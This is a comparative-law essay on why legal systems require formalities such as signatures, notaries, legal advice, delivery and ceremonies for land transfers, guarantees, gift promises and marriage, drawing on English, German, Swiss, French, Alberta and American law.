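English law accepts electronic signatures on land transfers, but as of June 2026 it still required a witness. HM Land Registry has accepted electronically signed transfers since July 2020. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, concluded in 2019 that the witness to a deed must be physically present, so watching by video is not enough.

A land contract needs no witness, which makes it easier to create by accident. According to LexisNexis' *Contracts*, *Re Stealth Construction* (2011) indicates that emails might contain everything the 1989 Act requires. Lawyers therefore mark their emails "subject to contract" until they are ready to commit. Parliament made the rule to prevent accidental contracts, but preventing them now depends partly on people remembering to add that phrase.

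German notaries have been able to produce the document electronically since 29 December 2025, according to the Bundesnotarkammer's *Rundschreiben Nr. 4/2025* (2025), a circular from the federal chamber of notaries. The parties still come to the office, where the notary can read the contract from a screen. They sign on a pad, and the notary adds a secure digital signature. Notaries may continue to use paper, and should do so for wills. At the first appointments, the Bundesnotarkammer (2025) reports, the parties could follow each change on screen as the notary made it. That may help them understand the contract better than a printout with handwritten corrections would.

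A law of June 2026 will also require notaries and public authorities to exchange many documents electronically from January 2027 (Mittelstand Cafe, *eNoVA-Pflicht ab 2027*, 2026). This should speed up the work after the notary appointment without changing the appointment.

In Germany, notarisation by video call is valid only where the legislature has expressly allowed it (Bundesnotarkammer, 2022). The permitted uses are mostly in company and register law. Founders can set up a limited company by video, but the extension described in the Bundesnotarkammer's *BNotK Aktuell* (2022) did not let them contribute land to it this way. The Bundestag widened the permitted uses in October 2026, but again for company and register matters (*Notarielle Online-Verfahren ausgeweitet*, 2026). The nurse in Leipzig could found a company from home, but to buy her flat, she or someone acting for her still has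 to go to a notary's office.

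## Why does the law make guarantors sign, and sometimes see a notary?

The cost of buying a home is obvious to the buyer. The nurse in Leeds pays a £21,000 deposit when she commits to buying the flat, and the rest a few weeks later. When she guarantees her brother's loan, she pays nothing at the time. She will owe money only if he fails to repay, which may be years away, and in the meantime he has the benefit of the loan. He is also the one asking, so refusing means telling him she doubts he will repay it.

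All this makes the risk easy to underestimate. Suppose the loan is £50,000 and she would owe all of it if he defaulted. She thinks the chance of default is 2%, which makes her expected loss £1,000. If the chance is really 15%, her expected loss is £7,500. If she would accept an expected loss of up to £3,000 to help him, she will sign a guarantee she would have refused had she known the real risk. Her actual loss, though, will be either nothing or £50,000, which is more than a year's pay, and she can't back out once the bank has lent the money.

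She can't rely on her brother for a better estimate. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the leading English case on family guarantees, the House of Lords observed that a husband desperate for bank finance can easily mislead his wife, even without meaning to. The problem also arises outside families. The Lords cited the case of Miss Burch, a junior employee who guaranteed her employer's overdraft without limit and gave the bank a charge over her flat, although she owned no shares in the company.

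Many of these guarantees are sensible. If a husband's business supports the family, his wife has good reason to help it borrow, and the House of Lords noted that loans secured on owners' homes provide significant capital for new small businesses. Most legal systems therefore allow such guarantees rather than ban them, and try to make sure that the guarantor understands the promise.

### The Swiss scale

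Switzerland has the most finely graded rules. Under article 493 of the Swiss *Code of Obligations* (1911, translated at droit-bilingue.ch), every guarantee must be in writing and must state the maximum the guarantor could have to pay. An unlimited guarantee like Miss Burch's would be invalid. A company that gives a guarantee only has to meet these two requirements.

An individual must also make the promise in a public deed, the Swiss version of a notarial act. For liability of up to 2,000 francs, the guarantor does not need a notary and can write the amount in the document by hand instead. If the liability is "joint and several", the guarantor must write that by hand too. Joint and several liability lets the creditor turn to the guarantor much sooner than under a simple guarantee, where the creditor normally has to wait until the debtor is bankrupt or has obtained a debt moratorium, or until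 debt collection has failed.

As an exception, even an individual can guarantee taxes, customs duties and similar debts to public authorities, or freight charges, in ordinary writing with a stated maximum. This is probably for the convenience of tax offices and carriers. A lower risk to the guarantor can't explain it, since a customs bill can be as ruinous as a bank loan.

A married guarantor also needs the other spouse's written consent, unless a court has separated the couple. The German text of Article 494 of the *Code of Obligations* requires consent to the particular guarantee, before or at the time the guarantor gives the guarantee. A spouse therefore can't give a general consent to future guarantees. The same applies to registered partners. Other provisions stop people from avoiding the rules by splitting a guarantee into small amounts, increasing it later or authorising someone else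 to sign.

The consent rule once exempted people listed in the commercial register as running a business, but parliament removed the exemption in 2005. That makes sense if the rule protects the household, because a spouse can lose the family savings even when the guarantor has business experience. The rule gives much less protection when the borrower is the guarantor's spouse, because a husband who wants his wife to guarantee his business debts will readily consent.

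### Writing out the amount

In France, an individual guarantor makes a personal statement instead of seeing a notary. Under Article 2297 of the Civil Code (reproduced by the law firm Hoche Avocats, 2022), the guarantor must state that they will pay what the debtor owes if the debtor defaults, up to an amount written in both words and figures. Without this statement, the guarantee is void. If the two amounts differ, the amount in words applies, so someone who writes "fifty thousand euros" and "€500,000" has guaranteed €50,000.

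A French guarantor can normally insist that the creditor pursue the debtor first. If there are several guarantors, each can ask the creditor to divide the claim among them. Guarantors lose these rights only if they acknowledge the loss in their own statement. They are still liable if they leave that acknowledgment out.

Before 2022, a guarantor dealing with a professional lender had to copy a statement from the Consumer Code by hand, word for word. The reform dropped the set wording and allowed typing, but guarantors must still enter the text themselves, so a bank can't print the statement and ask for a signature underneath. Guarantors who use a notary, or whose lawyer countersigns the document, don't need the statement, presumably because a professional has already explained the promise.

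Fixed wording is easy to check but lets a guarantor escape the guarantee over a copying error. Free wording avoids that problem, but courts now have to decide whether each statement shows that the guarantor understood the promise. Hoche Avocats expects new litigation about this.

Under the same reform, a professional creditor must warn an individual guarantor if the loan is unsuited to the borrower's finances (Chvika and Vasseur, 2021, *Les 10 points clés de la réforme du droit des sûretés*). A creditor that doesn't loses its claim to the extent of the guarantor's resulting loss. If the guarantee was out of proportion to the guarantor's income and assets when it was given, it is reduced to what the guarantor could afford then. These rules help even a guarantor who copied out the amount without thinking about it.

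Germany requires only a signed written promise from the guarantor, under section 766 of the Civil Code. If a guarantor pays on a promise that lacks this form, the guarantee becomes valid for the amount paid. French courts have likewise treated voluntary payment as confirming a defective guarantee.

Letting performance cure a missing formality is harder to defend for guarantees than for land. A buyer who completes a purchase has taken several deliberate steps, whereas a guarantor may pay simply because a frightening letter has arrived. *The Statute of Frauds and Related Legislation* (1985), a report by Alberta's Institute of Law Research and Reform, rejected the idea for this reason, agreeing with a view from British Columbia that a payment may be only "the confused reaction of someone confronted by a document".

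### Guarantors who need less protection

England still requires a signed note for a guarantee, although perjured witnesses are no longer the main worry. In *Actionstrength*, Lord Hoffmann pointed out that the Law Reform Committee reconsidered guarantees in 1953, by which time parties could testify, and recommended keeping the rule.

The committee was concerned about inexperienced people, but the guarantor in *Actionstrength* was a large glass manufacturer. Barrett (2010) argues in *Has the Statute of Frauds been rendered nugatory?* that the statute now matters little to consumers, since banks insist on written guarantees anyway. Oral guarantees arise mostly between businesses, which may not realise that a promise to see a supplier paid is a guarantee. New South Wales and South Australia have no general rule that guarantees must take a particular form.

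Barrett's main example comes from Western Australia, which kept the 1677 rule. A property company deposited A$50 million with a struggling bank after state officials orally guaranteed the money. The bank collapsed and the company lost about A$30 million. It also lost its claim against the state, because the officials had no authority to give the guarantee. But two of the three appeal judges thought the lack of writing need not have defeated a claim based on estoppel. The House of Lords had been much stricter in *Actionstrength*, though two of its judges said they dismissed that claim with reluctance or regret.

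Other legal systems try to separate guarantors who need a warning from those who don't. German law does this by experience, so section 350 of the Commercial Code exempts merchants from signing when they act in the course of business. A wholesaler can guarantee a customer's debt by telephone, but must sign to guarantee a daughter's rent. The managing director of a limited company usually isn't a merchant personally, so they must sign to guarantee the company's loan.

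Under the main-purpose exception, American courts enforce an oral guarantee if the guarantor's main aim was to gain an economic advantage for themselves rather than to help the debtor. If a landowner promises to pay a subcontractor's overdue bills so that the workers finish the landowner's building, the promise is close to an ordinary purchase of building work. Saint-Gobain's alleged promise to Actionstrength was of this kind. Barrett quotes the contract scholar Michael Furmston's view that courts in the United States and Australia would seem to reach a different result on those facts.

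The American test follows the reason for the rule more closely, but it requires a court to decide what the guarantor's purpose was, which can cause the kind of dispute that a signature would prevent. The German test is easier to apply in advance, but it lets an experienced merchant make a very bad one-sided promise by telephone. In Alberta, some members of the law reform institute wanted to exempt companies from the writing rule, but the majority would have kept it for every guarantor, because even a company gets no direct benefit from paying someone else's debt.

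### What English lenders must do

A signature shows that a guarantor agreed, but not why they agreed. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), a husband told his wife that the mortgage she was signing on their home was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. She signed without reading it, and his company's overdraft later passed £154,000. The House of Lords let the bank enforce the mortgage only up to £60,000, because the bank should have taken steps to make sure she understood the risk.

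*Etridge* set out those steps in detail. They apply whenever the relationship between the guarantor and the borrower is non-commercial, so the bank doesn't need to judge whether a particular wife trusts her husband too much. In outline:

- The bank writes to the guarantor directly. It explains that it needs a solicitor's confirmation that she has had the documents explained to her, and that she will then be unable to dispute that they bind her.
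- She chooses the solicitor. It can be the borrower's solicitor, but she must have the option of a different one.
- The bank sends the solicitor details of the borrower's existing debts and the new loan. If the borrower won't let the bank share them, the transaction can't go ahead.
- The solicitor meets her face to face, without the borrower, and explains in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. They discuss what she owns, and whether the borrower has other assets that could repay the loan.
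- The solicitor makes clear that the choice is hers, and asks whether she wants to proceed or to negotiate, for example for a lower limit.
- The solicitor confirms the advice to the bank in writing, but only if she agrees.

A bank could give the explanation itself, but most prefer not to because they worry that customers will later claim the branch manager promised to keep supporting the business. Banks apparently want written evidence of these conversations for much the same reason Parliament did in 1677.

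An unsigned guarantee is unenforceable, even if the guarantor understood it perfectly. The *Etridge* steps are not a strict form requirement like this. If the bank skips a step, the guarantor can have the guarantee set aside only if the borrower also misled her or put improper pressure on her. But the steps can do more than a signature, because the solicitor can ask questions and correct a mistake.

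They also have limits, which the judges acknowledged. The solicitor can advise against signing but normally can't stop it, since an adult is free to make an unwise decision. If the advice is poor and the bank has no reason to know, the guarantee stands and the guarantor has to sue the solicitor. The wives' lawyers argued that advice was often so perfunctory that the whole system was "a charade". Lord Nicholls did not go that far, but he called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases, so he set out minimum standards. He also accepted that only a ban on such guarantees could prevent all abuse, because nobody can supervise what couples say to each other at home.

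In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court extended the protection to loans only partly for someone else's benefit. Catherine Waller-Edwards had £150,000 in savings and a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000. Under the influence of her partner, a builder, she exchanged them for a house he was building, which the couple then mortgaged together. The bank knew that £39,500 of the loan, just over 10%, would pay off his car loan and credit card. When the relationship ended, she was living in a heavily mortgaged house that the loan terms did not allow her to occupy, and she could not afford the payments.

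The lower courts thought that too little of the loan went towards the partner's debts to require the *Etridge* steps. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a lender must take them whenever it can see that more than a trivial part of a joint loan is going towards one partner's own debts. A sliding scale would have matched the risk more exactly, but bank staff would have had to assess each couple individually.

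The court did not require separate advice for ordinary joint loans. If a couple borrow together to buy a second home, both appear to benefit, and most couples would gain nothing from paying for separate advice. But this distinction can harm a spouse, as it did in the case it comes from, *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* (1993). The husband had told the lender that the loan was for a second home, but used it to gamble on shares. His wife had signed without reading the papers, and the mortgage still bound her.

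Such disputes continue. In Judiciary NI's *Xcel-A-Rate Business Services LTD and Eamon Blaney and Carmel Blaney* (2026), a Northern Ireland court considered the case of a wife who had guaranteed her husband's debts at his request and let the lender's claim on the family home rank ahead of her own.

### Alberta's certificate

Alberta goes further. Under its Guarantees Acknowledgment Act, first passed in 1939, an individual's guarantee generally has no effect unless the guarantor appears before a lawyer, acknowledges having signed it, and signs a certificate. The lawyer must question the guarantor and be satisfied that they understand the guarantee. Weary notes in *That Must Be a Nice Document to Have* (2025) that no other Canadian province has an equivalent law.

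Until 2015, any notary public could do this. The 1985 report had discussed the problem that many Canadian notaries had no legal training, so they could not tell whether a guarantor understood a document that the notaries themselves did not understand.

The institute's board could not agree on whether the law should remain in force. The law's supporters thought that many people who sign for a friend or relative don't realise they may have to pay. They said the same of directors of small companies, who give up the protection of limited liability when they guarantee the company's debts.

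The opponents replied that every contract is risky and that most guarantors get something in return. Some own the company that is borrowing, while others want a son or spouse to prosper. An experienced businessperson would have to pay a lawyer for each new guarantee and learn nothing from it. The opponents also disliked a proposed $25 cap on the lawyer's fee, which they thought would not cover a proper explanation. Lawyers might refuse the work, or recover the cost elsewhere in the client's bill.

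The board left the decision to the legislature, which kept the certificate and now requires a practising lawyer. It also removed the limit on the fee, according to Mondaq's *Amendments to the Guarantees Acknowledgment Act (Alberta)*. The lawyer does not have to be independent. Mondaq's *Individual Guarantors in Alberta* (2015) reports that the legislature had planned to require independence from the borrower's lawyer but dropped the idea in December 2014.

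The opponents' point about benefits is fair for a company owner but weaker for a relative. A mother who guarantees her son's loan may be glad to help him, but that doesn't make him any less likely to default. Wanting to help may even be why she doesn't ask about the risk.

A more serious problem is that a certificate can be wrong. If the lender accepts it in good faith, the Act treats it as "conclusive proof" that the lawyer followed the procedure. In a 1984 case, a court upheld a guarantee even though the guarantor's own solicitor had issued a false certificate. Some Alberta judges have gone further and held that the certificate prevents guarantors from arguing that they didn't know what kind of document they were signing. Weary argues that the Act doesn't support this, because the certificate proves only that a lawyer held the interview, and the guarantor may still not have understood the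 document.

### Does advice work better than a signature?

A signature alone does not ensure that guarantors understand what they are agreeing to. Read (2015) reported in *The Independent* on research by the charity Citizens Advice into British guarantor loans, which require a friend or relative to back the borrower. The loans ranged from £1,000 to £7,500, at an average interest rate of 46.3%. Almost half of the guarantors who contacted the charity had not known the extent of their responsibilities, or that the lender would pursue them if the borrower fell behind.

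People rarely contact a charity about a loan that is going well, so the share among all guarantors is probably lower. The figures also can't show whether a lawyer would have helped, because they don't compare guarantors with and without legal advice.

In theory, advice should help most with large loans. Suppose a meeting with a solicitor costs £400 and the true risk of default is 15%. On a £50,000 loan, each guarantor who refuses after the meeting avoids an expected loss of £7,500. The meetings would pay for themselves if about one guarantor in 19 refused, ignoring any losses to the borrowers. On a £2,000 loan, the expected loss is £300, so the meeting would cost more than it could save. This is a good argument for something like the Swiss threshold, below which guarantees need only handwriting.

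How well a meeting with an adviser protects a guarantor depends on what they discuss. A guarantor may misunderstand the document, misjudge the borrower, or feel unable to say no. An Alberta lawyer has to check only that she understands the document. If the nurse understands the guarantee but wrongly thinks her brother has only a 2% chance of defaulting, she will pass the interview and still make a £6,500 mistake. The *Etridge* procedure handles this problem better because the solicitor receives the borrower's financial details. Pressure is the hardest problem to deal with, but a private meeting gives her a chance to refuse, and she can tell her family that she refused because of the adviser.

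The case for advice is strongest when the loan is large, the guarantor is related to the borrower, and the adviser has the borrower's figures. For an experienced company director, a signature is probably enough.

### Signing on a screen

Electronic signing has made it easier to give a guarantee. In *Golden Ocean*, the Court of Appeal accepted the typed first name "Guy" at the end of the last email as a signature, according to Mondaq's *An enforceable guarantee can arise from an exchange of emails*. That is reasonable for shipping businesses that negotiate by email every day, but the same statute covers the nurse, who also types her name at the end of her daily emails and doesn't think of it as a solemn act.

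France lifted its ban on electronic guarantees by private individuals in 2022. Chvika and Vasseur welcome the change because the whole process can now take place online. Typing "fifty thousand euros" still makes a guarantor think about the number, so the French rule probably keeps much of the warning that handwriting gave. Ticking a box beside a sum that the bank has already filled in would lose most of that warning. The law also requires the signing process to ensure that only the guarantor could have entered the text, but this guards against forgery more than haste.

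German law doesn't allow an ordinary guarantor to make the promise electronically. Alberta also requires an ink signature, but since 2020 it has allowed the lawyer to question the guarantor by video, and it made this option permanent in December 2024 (de Guzman, 2026, *The Video Conferencing Vestiges Of COVID-19*). The guarantor signs the certificate on paper while the lawyer watches.

Alberta may have been too strict about ink signatures and too relaxed about video calls. A guarantor who has just spent half an hour answering a lawyer's questions has been warned, whether she then signs with a pen or a mouse. But on a video call, the lawyer can't easily tell whether the borrower is in the room with her, off camera.

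## Why does promising a gift need more form than handing one over?

Suppose the nurse in Leipzig wants to give her nephew €10,000. If she hands him the cash, German law requires no form, and the money is his. If she gives him a signed letter promising to pay it next year, he can't make her pay, because a promise of a gift needs a notary. This seems backwards, since the cash is gone at once, while the promise leaves her a year to change her mind.

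But she has that year only because the letter doesn't bind her. If it did, she would be as committed as if she had paid, but she wouldn't yet have felt the loss. The usual explanation for requiring more form for a promise is that people notice what they are giving up when they hand it over.

### Making a promise binding

Section 518 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* requires a notary to record the promise of a gift. The nurse can't avoid this by giving her nephew an IOU as a present, because the same section requires a notary for that too. Becker notes in a German commentary on the code that merchants also need one. They can guarantee a customer's debt by telephone, but their business experience apparently doesn't exempt them when they promise a gift.

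Article 931 of the French Civil Code requires a notary for any document that makes a gift, and the recipient must expressly accept. French courts have long made an exception for the *don manuel*, a gift from hand to hand, because they read the article as regulating documents, and a handover doesn't involve one. A mother can give her daughter a ring or transfer €10,000 to her bank account this way, but she can't give her a house.

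Scotland has a lighter rule. Under the Requirements of Writing (Scotland) Act 1995, a promise to give something for nothing must be in a signed document unless it is made in the course of business. An uncle who tells his niece over dinner that he will pay her rent is not bound, but a brewery that orally promises a football club £2,000 may be. However, the uncle can't use the lack of a signed document to back out if he knowingly let his niece act on the promise and she would be materially worse off if he withdrew.

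English law generally enforces a promise only if something is given in return, which lawyers call consideration, so the nurse in Leeds is not bound by her promise of £3,000 to her niece. She can make it binding with a deed, which needs a witness but no lawyer. She could also charge her niece £1 for the promise, since English courts don't ask whether a price is fair.

American courts are warier of token payments, partly because, as Baron notes, such payments can hide fraud. As the seal declined, the contract scholar Samuel Williston drafted a model law in the 1920s that would have let people make a binding promise by signing a statement that they intended to be legally bound. Hardly any states adopted it.

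An American aunt therefore needs a workaround. Geis (2014), in *Gift Promises and the Edge of Contract Law*, proposes that she sign a contract with a willing friend that requires her to pay the niece. American law lets the niece enforce the contract because it was made for her benefit, and the aunt and her friend can make the niece's right irrevocable.

American courts may also help someone who has relied on a promise. In *Ricketts v Scothorn* (1898), a Nebraska grandfather promised his granddaughter $2,000 in writing so that she would not have to work. She gave up her job as a bookkeeper, and after his death the court made his estate pay.

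### The "wrench of delivery"

Under the common law, someone who gives away an object without a deed normally has to deliver it. In *Re Cole* (1964), a husband took his wife to a furnished house he had acquired in London and told her it was all hers. After he went bankrupt, the English Court of Appeal held that he had never delivered the furniture to her, so it was available to pay his creditors.

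Philip Mechem, an American law professor, gave the best-known defence of this rule in 1926. He argued that people may hardly know what they mean when they talk about giving something away, but they can't fail to understand when they hand it over. He called this the "wrench of delivery", in a passage that Baron quotes. A man who says "you should have this watch" may be giving it away, planning his will or being pleasant. Taking it off his wrist and handing it to his son forces him to decide which he means.

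Delivery also provides some proof of the gift. A son who has the watch is more believable than one who only says he was promised it. Mechem thought it "easier to fabricate a story than to abstract [steal] the property".

Handing over a gift also limits people to what they have. The nurse in Leipzig can promise €500,000 as quickly as €500, but she can't hand over €500,000. She also knows her rent and salary if she pays now, whereas she has to guess what they will be if she promises to pay next year.

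A giver can still hand over her life savings. Delivery makes the loss obvious but doesn't ensure that she can afford it, and German law doesn't require a notary for cash handed over as a gift, however large the sum.

Hirsch doubts that delivery makes people think at all. People can act as impulsively as they speak, and handing something over takes barely longer than saying the words. A written document would be a better warning. Delivery can also be ambiguous, since a person who hands over a car key may be giving the car or lending it.

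Hirsch is right that delivery is quick, but Mechem's argument depends more on the giver seeing the loss than on how long the act takes. The argument works well for a watch or a pile of banknotes, but less well for a bank transfer, where the giver can send €10,000 with a few taps and sees only a number change on a screen.

The common law doesn't apply the delivery rule consistently either. If the son already has the watch on loan, his father can give it to him just by saying so. Mechem defended this exception by arguing that an owner chooses words more carefully when someone else already has the object.

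The rule for trusts is harder to defend. An owner can declare that they now hold some shares in trust for a niece, and the declaration can bind them even if they keep the share certificates and never tell her. Mechem himself criticised this. Courts reduce the danger by refusing to treat casual remarks as declarations of trust.

### Cure by performance

If the nurse in Leipzig promises €10,000 by letter and pays it a year later, the payment makes the promise valid despite the missing form. Without this rule, she could in principle demand the money back after her nephew had spent it, because German law generally lets people reclaim money they paid without a legal reason, and a void promise is not one.

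Payment cures the missing form only for the amount she has paid. Suppose she promised him €500 a month for 20 months and stopped after six. He can keep the €3,000 he has received but can't sue for the other €7,000, so she can in effect decide before each payment whether to make it.

Swiss law is similar. Once the promisor has paid, the Swiss code, as translated at droit-bilingue.ch, treats the gift as one made from hand to hand. French law is stricter as written, because a giver can't confirm a defective notarial gift and has to make it again in the proper form. In practice, though, a giver who hands over the money has made a valid gift by hand. After the giver's death, heirs who voluntarily carry out a defective gift lose the right to object to its form.

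German law also lets performance make up for missing form in land contracts and guarantees. This rule suits gifts better than guarantees, because paying a promised gift usually gives the giver the warning that the promise lacked, whereas a guarantor may pay only because a creditor demands it.

Some givers are in a similar position. The nurse, for example, may pay because she wrongly believes that her letter binds her. The code still lets her nephew keep the money. Letting her reclaim it would be fairer to her, but then nobody who received a promised present could safely spend it until they knew why the giver had paid.

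### Is it worth enforcing promises of gifts?

The rules so far assume that some people should be able to make binding promises of gifts. Many American scholars have doubted that courts should put much effort into enforcing them. Fuller quoted a French description of the gift as a "sterile transmission", meaning that it moves wealth without creating any. He also thought people need some part of life where they can take back an assurance without being sued. Gamage and Kedem (2006) give the example of promising a spouse to do household chores, a promise few couples would want a judge to enforce.

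Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic study of law, explained in 1977 why a binding promise can still benefit both people. Suppose the niece in Leeds thinks there is a one-in-four chance that her aunt will not pay the promised £3,000. The promise is then worth £2,250 to her on average, and she can't rely on it when making plans. Her aunt would have to promise £4,000 to make it worth £3,000, but if the promise were binding, £3,000 would be enough. The aunt also gains if she cares about her niece, because she can do more good with the same money.

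Posner did not conclude that courts should enforce every such promise. According to Baron, he thought these promises usually involve small sums and arise in families, which have cheaper alternatives to a lawsuit. The aunt could give the money now or leave it in her will. If suing for £3,000 costs £2,000, enforcing the promise uses up most of the money.

Some promises made without a new payment are not gifts. A reprinted extract from Posner's article, *Gratuitous promises in economics and law* (2010), discusses a customer who agrees to pay a builder more after the builder runs into unexpected soil conditions. The customer may want a reputation for fair dealing, or may want to keep the builder from going bankrupt before finishing the work. Concerns about impulsive generosity barely apply to such promises.

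Enforcement could also discourage people from making promises. When Goetz and Scott published *Enforcing Promises* in 1979, American courts had widened liability for other kinds of promise but still didn't enforce promises of gifts. Goetz and Scott pointed out that a business can charge more for taking on a binding commitment, whereas an aunt who promises a gift gets nothing for it. If she is worried about losing her job, she may make no promise, and her niece loses even the 75% chance.

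This is a serious objection to enforcing every informal promise, but a weak one to enforcing promises made in a deed. An aunt can still make an ordinary promise if she wants to be free to change her mind, or sign a deed before a witness if she wants to be bound. The deed will also leave a court with much less to investigate.

People often promise gifts in a rush of gratitude or affection, and the American contract scholar Melvin Eisenberg argued in 1979 that a formal document can show they meant it. But he thought a document would not settle when to excuse the giver. Most people would excuse someone who has since become poor or whose relative has treated them appallingly, and courts would find it hard to decide what counts as poverty or ingratitude within a family.

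German courts do decide such questions. Even after a notary has recorded her promise, the nurse in Leipzig can refuse to pay to the extent that paying would endanger her own reasonable maintenance or the support she legally owes others. If she becomes unable to support herself after making the gift, she can generally ask for it back within ten years of giving it, unless she caused her poverty deliberately or through gross negligence. Her nephew can keep the gift by paying what she needs to live on.

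Even after handing over the cash, she can revoke the gift for gross ingratitude, meaning a serious wrong against her or one of her close relatives. She must do so within a year of learning that she has grounds, and she loses the right if she forgives him. She can't waive the right in advance.

These rules are evidence against the claim that courts couldn't manage the task, although they don't show that it is easy. They also suggest that the choice under the common law is harder than it needs to be. Courts have good reason to hesitate before enforcing a promise if it must be either unenforceable or as strict as a commercial contract, but a promise with an exception for hardship is less dangerous to make.

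In later work, Eisenberg argued that legal enforcement would make gifts too much like market transactions. Wessman (2008), in *Recent Defenses of Consideration*, rejects this argument and thinks contract law would be better off without consideration. Eisenberg's worry is somewhat persuasive for birthday presents, which would mean less if the giver feared a lawsuit. It is less persuasive when a niece is choosing a university, because she may be more grateful for money she can count on.

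### Baron's objections

Baron makes a more fundamental criticism, questioning the sharp distinction between gifts and bargains. Baron argues that the usual defence of formalities depends on an odd view of human nature, in which people are so generous as givers that they need a ceremony to slow them down, yet so greedy as recipients that they will lie about what they were given.

The two halves of the argument are more compatible than Baron suggests, because they describe different people in the same dispute, such as a careless uncle and a dishonest nephew. Baron accepts that impulsiveness and selfishness are not strictly inconsistent, but wants evidence that either is common enough to justify rules for everyone.

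Some of the evidence Baron cites, however, suggests that people may not need protection from their own quick generosity. In American research on kidney donation from the 1970s, 57% of the people who could have volunteered a kidney did so. Among those who donated, 61% said they had known immediately that they would. Few reported direct family pressure, and few had significant regrets afterwards.

But a kidney donor who decides in a second still goes through medical tests and an operation, and can withdraw along the way. The studies therefore show that people can be happy with a quick decision to give, but they don't show that people would be happy if their first words had bound them.

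Baron also suggests that legal rules may help to create the selfishness they guard against. Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, compared blood donation in England, where donors were unpaid, with the more commercial American system. He found that the American system had more shortages and less safe blood, and concluded that institutions can encourage or discourage altruism. Economists disputed both the data and the conclusion. Even if Titmuss was right about blood, his findings would be weak evidence that requiring a notary for gift promises makes people less generous.

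Baron has better evidence in the history of the rule. *Cochrane v Moore* (1890), which settled that English law requires delivery, concerned a quarter share in a racehorse, which could not be physically handed over. Two of the judges traced the rule to the medieval idea that property passes when possession does. The third, Lord Esher, said that a gift consists of giving and taking. None of them argued that delivery makes givers think or prevents fraud.

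The rules for wills also began by accident. When Parliament first required wills of land to be in writing, in 1540, it did not require a signature or witnesses. Its main aim was to restore landowners' power to leave land by will, which an earlier statute had taken away. Concern about perjury appears clearly only in 1677, and even then historians think Parliament also wanted more control over juries.

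Still, a rule can serve a new purpose after its original one is gone. Baron's own examples also show that some earlier judges thought about caution. In 1846, 80 years before Mechem made a similar argument, a Texas court noted that parents may talk loosely about having given property to a child when they are playful or angry.

Baron argues that gifts may not be one-sided. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss argued in 1925 that people in the societies he studied had a duty to give, accept and repay gifts. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described strangers in provincial French restaurants who pour their wine into each other's glasses. Nobody ends up with more wine, but they can now start a conversation. Baron asks why, if gifts are exchanges too, courts protect the expectations of traders but not those of relatives.

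Baron disputes the argument that families can rely on gratitude and social pressure instead of courts. Baron points out that businesses also keep most of their promises without being sued, yet nobody thinks this makes contract law unnecessary. And judges already decide emotional questions in other areas, such as child custody.

These are good reasons to take gifts seriously, but they don't show that a promise of a gift needs no form, because the return for a gift is vague. Baron explains that social scientists find people don't bargain over what they will get back for a gift, and that repaying a present with its exact equivalent can seem unfriendly. The nurse in Leipzig may hope that her nephew will visit more often, but she has not had to decide how many visits are worth €10,000. Haggling over the bicycle made the nurse in Leeds think about its value, a safeguard that people exchanging gifts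 usually lack.

Baron concludes that there is a case for abandoning the formalities of giving, because they present gifts as rare, suspect and unimportant. But Baron also sees a reason to keep them, since people may value a ceremony as a visible sign of commitment, whether or not it prevents fraud.

Hirsch prefers to match form to the situation, and so thinks there is a case for letting spoken words transfer an immediate gift between healthy people without delivery, much as words can make a contract. If one friend says "I hereby give you my Porsche" and the other says "Thank you", both can later testify about the conversation. A birthday or a graduation also gives the words some solemnity. Baron might welcome this result.

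The latest American *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, also proposes that courts uphold an undelivered gift if clear and convincing evidence shows that the giver intended it. Hirsch thinks this deserves consideration but notes that it goes beyond existing law.

Hirsch would keep stricter form for gifts that take effect when the giver can no longer testify. That is a better reason for strictness than a general suspicion of generosity. The nurse's promise to pay next year falls in between, because she will probably be alive to explain what she meant but has not yet felt the loss. A signed document, as in Switzerland and Scotland, would probably be enough for €10,000, especially with the German exception for hardship. Requiring a notary is easier to justify if she promises most of what she owns.

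## Why does marriage need notice, presence and a ceremony?

Getting married usually takes longer than promising someone €10,000, which a German notary can record in a single appointment. In England and Wales, a couple normally has to give notice, wait 28 days, and then hold a ceremony in front of officials and witnesses. Either of them can withdraw before the ceremony, because an Act of 1970 ended lawsuits for breaking off an engagement.

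Marriage also affects people outside the couple, since it can change who inherits, what taxes people pay and who may live in the country. The Law Commission's *Celebrating Marriage*, a summary of its 2022 report on weddings, explains that the state therefore needs to know whether two people are free to marry and whether they have done so.

### A civil wedding, step by step

Suppose the nurse lives in Leeds and her fiancé in Bradford. Each must have lived in their own district for at least seven days before giving notice there in person. They bring identity documents, proof of address and, if either has been married before, proof that the marriage is over. The registrar checks who they are, that both are at least 18, and that neither is already married. Because both must attend, the registrar may also notice if one seems frightened or confused.

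The register offices then display the notices for 28 days, so that anyone who knows of a legal obstacle, such as an existing marriage, can object. If nobody does, the couple receive a schedule, the document that authorises the wedding and that they later sign to record it. The authorities can shorten the wait, for example if one partner is terminally ill.

According to the Home Office's *Marriage and civil partnership referral and investigation scheme* (2023), the notice period rose from 15 days to 28 in March 2015 as part of a crackdown on sham marriages, which people enter into for an immigration advantage. In suspicious cases, the Home Office can extend the wait to 70 days while it investigates. The nurse may still use the four weeks to think, although the wait wasn't lengthened for that purpose.

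The wedding must take place at a register office or at a venue the council has approved, such as a hotel. A superintendent registrar, a second registrar and two witnesses attend. The public must be able to come in, and there can't be a religious service. The nurse and her fiancé each declare that they know of no legal reason why they can't marry. Each then uses a set form of words to take the other as husband or wife, so everyone in the room can hear that both consent.

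Finally, the couple and their witnesses sign the schedule, and a registrar enters the marriage in an electronic register. The nurse became the legal owner of her flat only on registration, but she is married as soon as she and her fiancé have both said the words.

Some of these steps are weak checks. During its review, the Law Commission did not come across a real example of a guest objecting before the vows. It also doubts that a notice at the local register office is an effective way to find out about an existing marriage, now that people move around so much. For example, few people who see a notice in Leeds will know that the bride already has a husband in Plymouth.

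The appointment with the registrar matters more, especially as protection against what the Law Commission calls predatory marriage, in which someone marries another person, often elderly, to exploit them financially. Some families have learned only afterwards that a parent with dementia had married. In England and Wales, marriage normally cancels an earlier will, so the new spouse can inherit ahead of the children.

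### Ceremonies that don't count

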